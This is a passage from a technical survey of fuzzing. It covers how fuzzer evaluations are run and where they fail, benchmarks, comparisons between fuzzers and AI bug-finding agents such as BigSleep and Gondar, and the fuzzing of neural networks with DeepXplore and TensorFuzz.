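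In *Fuzzing*, a set of reading notes on the paper, Reid (2020) describes these as empirical laws from a large study of AFL and libFuzzer, and quotes the paper's comparison with collecting baseball cards. The first few cards are easy to find, but each new one takes longer because most packs contain cards the collector already has. Fuzzing is harder still because bugs aren't equally common. If each remaining bug is half as likely to turn up as the one before, it takes twice as many inputs to find.

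This applies to a fuzzer whose setup stays the same. A new harness, sanitizer or input format can make a rare bug common, so once the curve has flattened, such a change often helps more than adding machines.

### Comparing two fuzzers

Researchers who invent a new fuzzer have to show that it beats an existing one. Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 papers that tried to do this and found something wrong with every evaluation. Seventeen of the papers didn't include the number of runs per experiment, and the reviewers assumed it was one.

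One run each is not enough. On nm, a utility that lists the names in a compiled program, one AFL run found over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800. Over 30 runs, AFLFast's median was almost three times AFL's. The comparison on nm also depended on the seeds and the length of the campaign:

| Starting files | Length | AFL, median crashes | AFLFast, median crashes | Significant difference? |
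|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty file | 24 hours | 448 | 1,239 | Yes |
| One valid file | 24 hours | 23 | 24 | No |
| Three sampled files | 6 hours | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Three sampled files | 24 hours | 14 | 8 | Yes |

A researcher could truthfully report any one of these rows, and the conclusion would depend on which row they chose. The table counts unique crashes by AFL's own rule, so the differences in actual bugs may be smaller. On cxxfilt, where Klees and colleagues could count bugs, AFLFast found far more crashes than AFL but only slightly more bugs, and the difference in bugs just missed statistical significance.

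"Evaluating Fuzz Testing" recommends many runs per fuzzer (its experiments used 30), at least 24 hours per run, several sets of seeds including an empty file, the number of known bugs found as the main measure, and a statistical test, usually the Mann-Whitney U test. This test ranks the runs of both fuzzers together and estimates how often chance alone would separate them at least as clearly.

The test needs enough runs to detect a difference. *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024), a review of 150 later fuzzing papers, gives an example in which one fuzzer's three runs cover 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 pieces of code and another's cover 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208. The second fuzzer looks clearly better, but the test uses only the order of the results. Six results can be divided between the two fuzzers, three each, in 20 ways. In two of those, all of one fuzzer's results are higher than all of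 the other's, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 2/20, or 10%, and three runs each can never pass the usual 5% threshold. With five runs each there are 252 ways, and the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.8%.

The reviewed papers appeared between 2018 and 2023, and most of their authors could have read the earlier advice. Even so, 63% of the papers used no statistical test, 73% gave no measure of uncertainty, and 55% used fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment. The papers did better on run length, with only 27% using runs shorter than 23 hours.

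Many papers also count CVEs, the public identifiers for reported vulnerabilities, as evidence that a fuzzer is useful in practice. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 CVEs from 35 papers. Developers had fixed or acknowledged 43% of them and ignored 20%. 11% were invalid, and the remaining 26% were still not public.

The reviewers then tried to reproduce results from eight papers. They couldn't fully confirm the claims of any of them.

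| Fuzzer | What Schloegel and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| MemLock | On one target, it found the reported crashes only with an artificially small stack, which the paper didn't mention. On three targets it had more "unique" crashes than AFL but three bugs to AFL's four. |
| SoFi | Browser developers had rejected all seven of its claimed vulnerabilities in major browser engines. Parts of the code were missing. |
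| DARWIN | It had the best median coverage on 4 of 18 programs, compared with 15 of 19 in the paper. Changing its mutation settings at random worked about as well. |
| FuzzJIT | The paper reported 16% to 33% more coverage than its rival Fuzzilli. The reviewers measured 2% to 12% less. |
| EcoFuzz | It found more paths, but on two of three programs it covered less code than AFL and AFLFast. |
| PolyFuzz | The published files gave it seeds that covered 814 edges, while a rival's covered 218. Its developers said the original experiments used the same seeds. |
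| Firm-AFL | Missing files and instructions allowed only a partial reproduction. |
| FishFuzz | Its coverage measurement included sanitizer code that only FishFuzz tracked. Without that code, its lead over AFL++ on one program fell from 8.4% to 1.7%. |

The table shows how many ordinary choices can produce an apparent improvement, but not how often fuzzing papers fail to reproduce, because the reviewers picked papers whose evaluations had caught their attention. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) reports a similar problem with fuzzers that use neural networks to guide mutation. On 23 programs, these fuzzers did worse than ordinary ones at both coverage and finding bugs, contrary to the original papers.

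### What the benchmarks measure

Testing on a shared set of programs makes it harder for researchers to choose targets that suit a new fuzzer. *Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020) is a benchmark that puts 118 real bugs, which developers had already fixed, back into current versions of seven programs. It includes a small check for each bug, so nobody has to work out afterwards which bug caused a crash.

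Magma records whether a fuzzer reaches, triggers and detects each bug. For example, if the bug is a missing length check before data is copied, the fuzzer reaches it when the copying code runs, triggers it when the data is too long for the buffer, and detects it by reporting a failure. A fuzzer that reaches many bugs but triggers few probably needs better mutations, while one that triggers many but detects few needs a better sanitizer.

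FuzzBench ranks fuzzers mainly by how many branches they cover. Coverage was its only measure at launch, but researchers have since used FuzzBench to count bugs too, as Fioraldi and colleagues did when testing AFL's design. Researchers can measure coverage on any program, while a benchmark like Magma requires people to study and restore each bug by hand.

Artificial bugs can make benchmark results misleading. LAVA-M, an older benchmark, has 2,265 artificial bugs in four programs, all of one type, and each needs a particular magic value in the input. *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation* (Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2022) discusses a fuzzer that did extremely well on LAVA-M. Critics pointed out that nearly all of its success came from copying magic values out of the program, rather than from its new search method based on gradient descent, which had seemed to be the reason.

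The problem remains with real programs. Wolff and colleagues compared four fuzzers on lcms, a colour-management library, with two sets of starting files. When the files came from earlier libFuzzer campaigns, AFL++ ranked first and libFuzzer last. When they came from AFL campaigns, libFuzzer with the Entropic schedule ranked first and AFL last. A fuzzer seems to gain less from starting files made by a similar fuzzer, probably because it would have found them anyway. Across 11 programs, larger targets also favoured AFL++ over libFuzzer.

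Developers can also tune a fuzzer to a benchmark without meaning to. AFL++'s developers ran more than 100 FuzzBench experiments in two years. The experiments helped them improve the fuzzer quickly, but led to concern that some of the improvement was specific to FuzzBench's programs.

### Does coverage predict bugs?

A fuzzer can't find a bug in code that never runs, so higher coverage should mean more bugs found. Schloegel and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing a strong correlation between the two, but warn that coverage may still be a poor substitute for counting bugs. Both can be true because coverage and bug counts rise together during a campaign. This is enough to produce a strong correlation, but a fuzzer with 2% more coverage than another won't necessarily find more bugs.

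Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, measured how many faults fuzzers miss in code they run. They planted 141,278 faults in seven programs by making small changes, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than or equal to" or adding 16 to a size limit. AFL++, which did best of the four fuzzers they tested, ran the code containing 30.9% of the faults but detected only 28.3% of those, or 8.8% of the total. With AddressSanitizer, it detected 34.2% of the faults in the code it ran.

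Some of the misses were unavoidable, since earlier studies estimate that 10% to 23% of such changes don't affect what the program does. But most of the undetected faults that the researchers examined changed the program's behaviour without crashing it. A better oracle would help more with these than extra coverage would.

*Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different way to compare fuzzers. Like AFLFast's designers, Xu, Liu and colleagues model fuzzing as a Markov chain, but each state is the current input together with everything the fuzzer stores, including its corpus. The fuzzer's code determines the probability of each move between states, so these probabilities can stay fixed even though the fuzzer adapts.

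Their basic measure is the share of executions that trigger a bug, averaged over repeated runs. In the model, the gap between this share and its long-run value shrinks roughly in proportion to

√(*δ* / *T*)

where *T* is the number of executions and *δ* is larger for fuzzers that explore the possible inputs more slowly. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many executions. For a real fuzzer, *δ* is usually impossible to calculate because its internal state is too complicated, so Xu and colleagues score each fuzzer by how far its bug rate is from one based on all the bugs that any of the fuzzers found. A lower score is better.

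They ran nine fuzzers on 18 FuzzBench programs for 72 hours each. Coverage was mostly flat after the first few hours, while the bug measures kept changing. The fuzzers' ranking also depended on the target. On libhtp, a library for parsing web traffic, AFL and AFL++ scored 0.01, Honggfuzz 0.03 and libFuzzer 0.05 (lower is better). On the PDF library poppler, Honggfuzz did best with 0.10, and AFL++ scored 0.33. In their analysis, 24 hours was long enough to evaluate many of the fuzzers on FFmpeg, but even 47 hours was too short on the text library HarfBuzz.

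This is good evidence that a flat coverage curve is a poor reason to end a comparison. But the new score has weaknesses too. Bugs that none of the nine fuzzers found can't affect it, and the basic measure counts repeated triggers of the same bug, so someone still has to decide which crashes are duplicates. The theory also did little to narrow the range of *δ* in practice. On libhtp, the data gave a lower limit of zero, which excludes no values, for all four fuzzers that the paper reports.

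### Has AFL++ improved?

If many published improvements are smaller than they look, the fuzzers that adopt them should improve slowly. *SoK* (2026; short for "systematization of knowledge", a common label for review papers) tested this on AFL++, which has adopted more academic ideas than most fuzzers. The study used 645,000 CPU-hours, or about 74 years on a single processor core, to measure how AFL++'s coverage had changed over the years and what individual features contributed. Some techniques helped in isolation, but overall progress in reaching new code had largely stalled. The study found the same pattern in LibAFL and in Fuzzilli, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines.

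They also surveyed 405 fuzzing papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Sixty of these extended AFL or AFL++, but the fuzzers' developers had adopted few of the extensions. The main obstacles were results that others couldn't reproduce, dependence on complicated outside software, and too little practical benefit. AFL++'s maintainers described a growing gap between academic research and what they could use.

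Schiller's doctoral dissertation, *Open Challenges in the Field of Fuzzing* (2026), appears to describe the same research. It covers six years of AFL++ releases and adds that performance got worse in some cases.

Reaching new coverage takes exponentially more computing power, which probably explains part of the plateau. A technique that makes a fuzzer twice as efficient helps about as much as doubling the number of machines, which might add only one bug a day on Böhme and Falk's figures. It would barely raise the final coverage on a benchmark, but it would halve the time needed to get there. Coverage also doesn't measure improvements to oracles, such as the SAND method for running sanitizers less often. The results therefore show that AFL++ isn't reaching much more code than it used to, but not that it has stopped getting better at finding bugs.

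Schiller found that restarting the fuzzer from time to time improved exploration and increased the number of bugs found. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the first input that reaches some new code and usually discards later ones with the same coverage, even if they would have been better seeds. Schiller calls this input shadowing. Restarting gives other inputs a chance to come first. In 2018, Klees and colleagues had suggested trying restarts, after noticing that no single run on cxxfilt found all nine bugs.

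## How fuzzing compares with AI systems that look for bugs

Language models can now find vulnerabilities by reading source code, but evidence from 2026 suggests that fuzzing is still worth running. In the most direct comparison, a fuzzer and a language-model agent searched the same program for six months. They found similar numbers of vulnerabilities, and many were found by only one of the two.

### Fuzzilli and BigSleep

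*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), from Google's security research team Project Zero, counts the bugs that two of Google's automated tools reported in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. V8's developers already test and fuzz it heavily, so the remaining bugs tend to be complicated.

Fuzzilli is a greybox fuzzer for JavaScript engines. According to Changelog's *Fuzzilli*, it mutates programs in its own intermediate language, FuzzIL, and translates the results into JavaScript. A simplified FuzzIL program might look like this:

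```
v0 = number 5
v1 = list [v0, v0]
v2 = call method "slice" on v1 with argument v0
```

Fuzzilli can change the number, pick another method, or pass the list as the argument instead of the number. Each change still produces JavaScript with valid syntax. However, Google's V8 security team pointed out in slides for the 2023 HITCON conference that nearly all the programs a fuzzer tries are about one mutation away from its corpus. A bug that needs several changes at once is hard to reach unless some of the intermediate programs also increase coverage.

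BigSleep is an agent, meaning a language model that can use tools and decide its next step from the results. It grew out of Naptime, a 2024 project in which Google gave models specialised tools for vulnerability research. In an early test, Project Zero (2024) used BigSleep to look for variants of bugs already fixed in the database SQLite. Project Zero reasoned that a known bug gives the model a concrete starting point, since similar mistakes often occur elsewhere in the code. BigSleep found a memory error in SQLite code that was not yet in an official release. SecurityWeek reported that Google's researchers could not find the same error by fuzzing.

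Many copies of Fuzzilli run continuously on V8, and the first of these usually pick up new code within a few hours. BigSleep runs once a day, with instructions to review the latest changes and write a test case for any bug it finds. Both tools send their findings to ClusterFuzz, a Google system that sorts crashes and files bug reports. This makes the tools fairly easy to compare.

### How the count changes the winner

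Groß's comparison covers April to September 2026, because BigSleep's automatic reviews of V8 only began in April. The tool with the higher count depends on which reports he includes:

| Reports counted | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Labelled vulnerabilities that led to a fix | 37 | 45 |

BigSleep leads in the first row, but its count includes many problems with how V8 was configured or integrated with other code, such as a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings that didn't work properly yet. These bugs were real but had little effect on security. Counting only vulnerabilities removes most of them and puts Fuzzilli well ahead.

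The second row still includes duplicates and reports of behaviour that the developers intended. ClusterFuzz filed one Fuzzilli report and closed it the same day, without any developer touching it, because the test case had stopped crashing V8. The report was probably a duplicate of a bug that someone had just fixed, which ClusterFuzz missed because the two crashes had slightly different stack traces. The same weakness of stack hashing inflates bug counts in academic studies.

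For the third row, Groß excluded reports that developers had marked as duplicates or intended behaviour, and required at least one code change that fixed the reported problem. 21% of Fuzzilli's labelled vulnerabilities met these criteria, compared with 47% of BigSleep's. This is the most useful of the three counts, but the tools differ by only eight reports out of the 82 remaining, which Groß calls roughly a tie. If each report had been equally likely to come from either tool, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 44% of the time.

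He gives no cost per bug. Google has done some work to make ClusterFuzz efficient but not BigSleep, and it hasn't tuned either system to find bugs as cheaply as possible. A cost comparison would therefore partly measure how much engineering each system has received.

### How much the two tools overlap

The specific bugs that the two tools reported overlapped by 25%. Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that developers may fix a bug soon after one tool reports it, before the other can find it.

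Groß therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and estimated that about 60% could be found by both approaches, whether or not both had reported them. By either figure, a substantial share of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one approach, so he recommends that software vendors use both.

Two AI agents can also find different bugs, so low overlap between fuzzers and agents doesn't necessarily mean that they are good at different kinds of bug. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, describes a test by the security vendor Echo. Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on the same three open-source projects, with the same instructions for finding and checking bugs. The models produced 446 findings, and 121 remained after Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and findings in code that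 no input could reach. Only one of the 121 was found by all three models, and 100 came from a single model. By this measure, the three models' findings overlapped less than those of BigSleep and Fuzzilli, though the targets were different.

Given Echo's result, a new model could also change which V8 bugs BigSleep finds, even if the total stayed the same. The comparison also depends on the fuzzer. Fuzzilli is a specialised tool that Groß himself wrote, and a general fuzzer with harnesses as sparse as GStreamer's would probably do much worse against an agent. However, BigSleep was used each day to review new changes, so the count doesn't measure what an agent would find if it spent weeks on all of V8.

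### Fuzzing programs that agents wrote

Fuzzing can also test how reliable AI-written software is. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (September 2026), Barton Miller's group had AI agents write new versions of ten Linux utilities and fuzzed both these and the human-written originals. The utilities ranged from `cat`, which prints files, to the build tool `make` and the file viewer `less`, which has over 17,000 lines of code.

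The agents, led by Claude Opus 4.8, worked from the manuals and could not read or run the originals. Other agents then used sanitizers and debuggers to audit each program for security problems, and sent it back for repairs until they found nothing serious or reached 20 audits. The researchers barred the agents from fuzzing so that the final test would be independent.

That test used classic random fuzzing and AFL++. The random fuzzing, much like Miller's in 1988, used 4,280 test cases of up to 100 megabytes and randomly chosen command-line options. AFL++ ran one campaign that mutated each program's input data and another that mutated its command-line arguments. The researchers traced every failure to its cause, so the table counts bugs in each version rather than crashing inputs.

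| Found by | Crashes, human-written | Hangs, human-written | Crashes, AI-written | Hangs, AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic fuzzing only | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AFL++ only | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The human-written programs had 19 failures and the AI-written ones had five. AFL++ found more than classic fuzzing did, but none of the 17 crashes appeared with both methods.

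The way each fuzzer delivered its input probably explains most of this difference, which weakens the case for keeping the older method. Classic fuzzing found three of its seven crashes in `less`, which needs a terminal that the AFL++ setup could not provide. Another three were in a library that the file-transfer program `tnftp` uses for editing commands at its prompt, so AFL++ may have missed them for the same reason. The remaining crash was in the shell `dash`, where AFL++ had no such disadvantage.

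Fuzzing found no crashes in the agents' own code. Both crashes in the AI-written programs came from existing libraries, as did one of the three hangs. The other two hangs were very long calculations. In one, the AI-written version of `ptx`, an indexing tool, took more than ten minutes on a 2.6-megabyte file with no line breaks, because its running time grew with the square of the file's size. The agents had instructions to avoid unnecessarily slow methods, but the problem remained after their audits.

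The audits found other problems that fuzzing would miss. For instance, an agent noticed that `tnftp` printed a server's replies directly to the screen, so a malicious server could send control commands to the user's terminal. This doesn't cause a crash or hang, so neither fuzzer would have reported it.

A program with a low failure count can still work poorly. The AI-written `make` passed all its own tests and more than 20 audits, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers found the missing features by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages. The AI-written `tnftp` avoided one crash partly because it ignores accented letters and other non-English characters that the original accepts.

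### Bugs that years of fuzzing missed

Models have also found bugs in code that people had fuzzed for years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries all came from OSS-Fuzz. Such a proof covers every possible input, while a fuzzer checks only the inputs it runs. However, a proof covers only the properties that someone chose to state, and each property takes much more work to prove than to test by fuzzing.

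Models can also use information that a fuzzer ignores, because a fuzzer only uses information from running the program. VentureBeat describes a case in which fuzzing and manual analysis had found nothing in GhostScript, a widely used program for processing PDF and PostScript files. Claude read the history of changes to the code and found an old fix that added a missing safety check. It then looked for other places that needed the same check and found one in a different file.

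Finding a large number of bugs is weaker evidence that models find what fuzzers miss. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. Some of that code may have had little fuzzing, and a good fuzzing harness might have found many of the same flaws.

Counting vulnerabilities also gives each one equal weight, however serious it is. According to a Google analysis reported in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026), the vulnerabilities AI discovers are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. The finding isn't specific to V8, but if it holds there, BigSleep's 45 vulnerabilities could matter more than the small lead suggests.

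A bug report is also more useful if it comes before the bug reaches users. Google's BigSleep and its patching agent, CodeMender, check every proposed change to Chrome's code once a day. In May 2026 they stopped over 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, according to a Google statement in Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*.

Agents have a clearer advantage with logic bugs, in which a program breaks one of its own unwritten rules without crashing. For example, a banking program might let a customer withdraw the same money twice. Fuzzers can find these bugs if a tester writes the rule as an assertion, but the tester has to think of the rule first. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best.

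### Running a line without triggering its bug

A fuzzer can run faulty code many times without finding the fault. Consider a program that calculates an average:

```
average = total / count
```

This line fails only when the list is empty. A list of five numbers and a list of one may give the same coverage, so coverage feedback doesn't steer a fuzzer toward the list of one, even though the shorter list is closer to empty. Someone reading the code can see that `count` must not be zero and look for an input that makes it zero.

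*More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes a benchmark of 54 vulnerabilities in 22 open-source Java projects. It was written by Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for automated bug-finding systems. The team ran Jazzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer for Java, on 50 processor cores for 24 hours per target. Jazzer never reached the vulnerable code in 25 cases, reached it without triggering the vulnerability in 21, and triggered the vulnerability in eight.

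Jazzer had also triggered eight with three cores and 12 hours, so 33 times as much computing power did not increase the number. On Böhme and Falk's figures, the larger run should have found about five more. But half of the targets had reached 95% of their final coverage within 15 minutes. The remaining vulnerabilities mostly needed inputs with a particular structure and meaning, such as a valid archive with carefully chosen contents, and random mutation rarely produces those.

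### Systems that combine the two

Language models can write harnesses and mutate seeds for a fuzzer, but they can also work on particular parts of the program while the fuzzer runs. Team Atlanta's system, Gondar, does this in three steps:

1. A code-analysis tool lists the places where the program does something security-sensitive, such as running a system command. Further checks, including one by an agent, reduce thousands of candidates to a few hundred.
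2. A second agent reads the code that leads to each place and writes inputs intended to reach it.
3. A third agent takes inputs that got there and tries to turn them into ones that trigger a vulnerability.

Jazzer runs alongside the agents and exchanges inputs with them. It mutates their failed attempts, some of which need only a small change to succeed. In one case, an agent built an archive file with nearly the right contents, and Jazzer eventually mutated it into a file that triggered the bug. Seven of the 54 vulnerabilities turned up only when the agents and the fuzzer worked together.

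| System | Vulnerabilities triggered | Total cost | Cost per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazzer alone, 50 cores | 8 | $3,264 | $408 |
| Gondar with GPT-5 nano | 27 | $182 | $7 |
| Gondar with GLM-5 | 35 | $392 | $11 |
| Gondar with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 to 41 | About $2,400 to $3,100 | $66 to $74 |

In a version of Gondar, removing the agent that triggers vulnerabilities reduced the number triggered from 37 to 18. Removing the agent that reaches the code reduced the number of vulnerabilities reached from 42 to 29.

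These results probably overstate how much Gondar would help on an arbitrary program. Team Atlanta built both the system and the benchmark, took 20 of the vulnerabilities from the contest that Gondar was designed for, and planted another 15 itself. Many of the vulnerabilities also need structured inputs, which suit language models. Most of the models are from 2025, so the costs are out of date.

*The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, a system from the National University of Singapore that uses a fuzzer to check an AI agent's reasoning. When the agent judges a piece of code to be safe, it must write the conditions that make it safe as assertions in the program. The fuzzer then tries to break each assertion. If the fuzzer succeeds, the agent decides whether the code has a bug or the assertion needs correcting.

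This helps with bugs that develop in stages. A program might store two numbers that should match but don't, and crash only much later, when another function uses them. Ordinary coverage gives a fuzzer no sign that the mismatch matters. An assertion that the numbers must match stops the program as soon as they differ. CODE-AUGUR also measures how close each input comes to breaking an assertion, so the fuzzer can progress gradually, much as libFuzzer's value profile allows for comparisons.

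On two benchmarks, CODE-AUGUR found 34% to 370% more bugs than other agent-based systems, including Team Atlanta's winning entry. It also found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used open-source projects, 16 of which developers have confirmed or fixed. The assertions can stay in the code after the search ends. In GPSD, which reads data from satellite navigation receivers, one assertion showed that the developers' first fix for a bug was incomplete, and it caught related mistakes over the next four months.

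The method still depends on the agent understanding the code. If it misunderstands what a function should do, it can write an assertion that permits the bug, and the fuzzer won't find a violation. Assertions that forbid correct behavior cause false alarms, and the agent can spend a lot of time and money correcting them. Most of the assertions so far are simple limits on single values or array sizes, so passing them doesn't show that a whole program is secure.

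## Fuzzing a trained network

A neural network is a poor target for an ordinary fuzzer because nearly every input runs the same code. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and passes on a single number, its activation. Training sets the weights, so no programmer writes the rules that they encode. In code, a small network comes down to two lines:

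```
hidden = max(0, weights_1 × input + bias_1)
output = weights_2 × hidden + bias_2
```

A trained network runs the same lines of code in the same order whether its input is a photograph of a cat or of a lorry. The underlying software does contain branches, but Odena and Goodfellow (2018) point out in *TensorFuzz* that many of them depend on the size of the matrices, which is the same for every input. A fuzzer guided by edge coverage would keep the first photograph and discard nearly all the others, even if one of them made the network mistake a lorry for a cat.

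*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compared code coverage with neuron activation in 15 networks. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of each network's Python code. Those inputs strongly activated at most 33.1% of the neurons in any network, and at most 1.5% in the three large image classifiers.

When a network fails, it usually returns a wrong answer instead of crashing, so a fuzzer needs a different oracle as well as different feedback.

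### Neuron coverage and DeepXplore

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test drives above a chosen threshold:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds *t* on at least one test) / (all neurons)

Suppose a network has four neurons and the threshold is 0.5.

| Test | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
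| Image A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Image B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 50% |
| Image C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 75% |

A fuzzer using this feedback would keep images A and C and discard B, which activates the same two neurons as A. The result depends heavily on the threshold. The same three images cover all four neurons at a threshold of 0.25 but only one at 0.75.

This dependence makes published figures hard to compare. Odena and Goodfellow cite a test in which 25 random images of handwritten digits brought a digit classifier close to 100% coverage. With a threshold of 0.75, Pei and colleagues measured only 58% to 84% coverage on their three digit classifiers, using the full test set of 10,000 images.

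DeepXplore itself is closer to whitebox testing than to greybox fuzzing. It computes gradients, which show how a network's output would change if each number in the input changed slightly, and uses them to choose its changes. It also needs at least two networks trained for the same task. Starting from an image that they all classify as, say, a car, it picks one network at random and changes the image in small steps to increase this total:

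(the other networks' confidence in "car") − λ₁ × (the chosen network's confidence in "car") + λ₂ × (the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet)

The first two terms push the networks towards disagreement, and the third raises neuron coverage. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. DeepXplore keeps the image realistic by limiting how it can change, for example by allowing only a change in brightness. When the networks disagree, DeepXplore reports a failure. This is a form of differential testing, and it works poorly when the networks are nearly identical. For example, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps between two digit classifiers whose training sets differed by one image.

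DeepXplore tested 15 networks with 2,000 starting inputs each and found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network. One car-steering network correctly turned left at a bend, but turned right, towards the guardrail, when DeepXplore darkened the image slightly.

The coverage term contributed less than these totals might suggest. Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on digit images three times with the term and three times without it:

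| Run | Disagreements without the term | Disagreements with it | Average change to the image without the term | Average change with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 237.9 | 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 194.6 | 253.2 |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 170.8 | 182.7 |

The term raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by about a tenth. Pei and colleagues argue that the remaining disagreements are more diverse, and that many of the extra ones found without the term share a cause. They may be right, but they measure diversity by how far each image moved from its own starting image, so a set of images could score highly because DeepXplore changed them all a lot in the same way.

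Later researchers refined the idea by comparing each neuron's output with the range it showed on the training data. Three of their criteria appear in most of the later studies:

| Criterion | What a test has to reach |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | A new section of the neuron's training range, after dividing that range into *k* equal sections |
| Boundary coverage | A value above or below the training range |
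| Strong activation coverage | A value above the training range |

### TensorFuzz

TensorFuzz brought the greybox loop itself to neural networks. Odena and Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, wanted a measure that treats a network's activations together, because criteria that count neurons one by one are easy to satisfy with a few examples. The fuzzer repeats these steps:

1. Choose a seed from the corpus, strongly favouring recent ones.
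2. Mutate it. For an image, this means adding random noise, sometimes with a limit on how far any pixel can move from the original. For text, it means inserting, deleting or replacing one character.
3. Run the network and record its activations, often only those of the last layer or the one before it.
4. Find the stored set of activations that is closest to the new one.
5. If the distance between them is greater than a set limit, add the input to the corpus and store its activations.
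6. Check the output for a failure, using a rule that the tester supplies.

Here is the calculation from the fourth and fifth steps for a network with two recorded activations and a distance limit of 1. The corpus starts with two inputs, whose activations are (1, 2) and (4, 6).

| New activations | Closest stored activations | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 2) | (1, 2) | 0.5 | Discard |
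| (4, 3) | (4, 6) | 3 | Keep |
| (4, 3.5) | (4, 3) | 0.5 | Discard |

The fuzzer would have kept the third input if it had arrived before the second. If the distance limit is too small, almost every input counts as new, and if it is too large, the corpus stops growing. Searching the whole corpus for the closest match would be slow, so TensorFuzz uses an approximate search.

Odena and Goodfellow compared TensorFuzz with random search on three problems:

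| Problem | What counts as a failure | TensorFuzz | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical errors in a digit classifier | An invalid number, such as the result of dividing zero by zero | Found in all 10 runs | Found in none of 10 runs |
| A digit classifier and a compressed copy | The two give different answers | Found for 70% of the starting images | No new disagreements with the same number of mutations |
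| A language model that writes one character at a time | A word from a list of ten forbidden words | 6 of the 10 words in 24 hours | 1 of the 10 words in 24 hours |

The first problem shows why random mutation can be preferable to gradients. A gradient can guide a search towards a larger or smaller number, but not towards an invalid output, because no ordinary output is measurably closer to being invalid than another. The researchers deliberately built the classifier with an unsafe calculation, so the experiment shows that TensorFuzz can find such errors but not how common they are. None of the original digit images triggered the error.

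In the second experiment, the compressed copy stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images, so an ordinary accuracy test would have found no difference. TensorFuzz changed each pixel value in those images by at most 0.4, so that most of the results would still be recognisable digits.

The evidence from the language model is weaker. The researchers ran each method once, and both methods also made the model repeat words, which was the other failure the researchers were looking for. The model was a small network trained on Shakespeare and had little in common with current language models apart from predicting text. DeepXplore and TensorFuzz are now mainly of historical interest, but later tools still use their two kinds of feedback.

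### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Most studies of neuron coverage count adversarial examples as faults. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes the network give a wrong answer. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that testing tools probably found such faults because they searched for them directly, and that high coverage contributed little. DeepXplore's results fit this explanation, since it found more disagreements without the coverage term.

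*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested the connection on a larger scale. The researchers took two standard methods for making adversarial examples and added a term that evens out the activations within each layer, which pushes quiet neurons above the threshold. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 sets of test images with different levels of coverage, more than 200,000 images in all. The eight networks they tested recognised digits, classified small photographs or steered a car.

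They then checked whether higher coverage went along with three useful properties. Each row of the table covers 64 results.

| Property of the test images | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| They make the network fail | 2 | 33 |
| They look natural | 1 | 44 |
| They lead to a balanced mix of answers | 3 | 21 |

The third property matters because a set of digit images that the network always reads as "3" tests very little of its behaviour. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so raising coverage pushes images towards those classes.

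Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, but they don't conclude that it is useless. Their method forces inactive neurons to activate, while a greybox fuzzer uses coverage only to decide which inputs to keep. The study is therefore stronger evidence against DeepXplore's approach than against TensorFuzz's.

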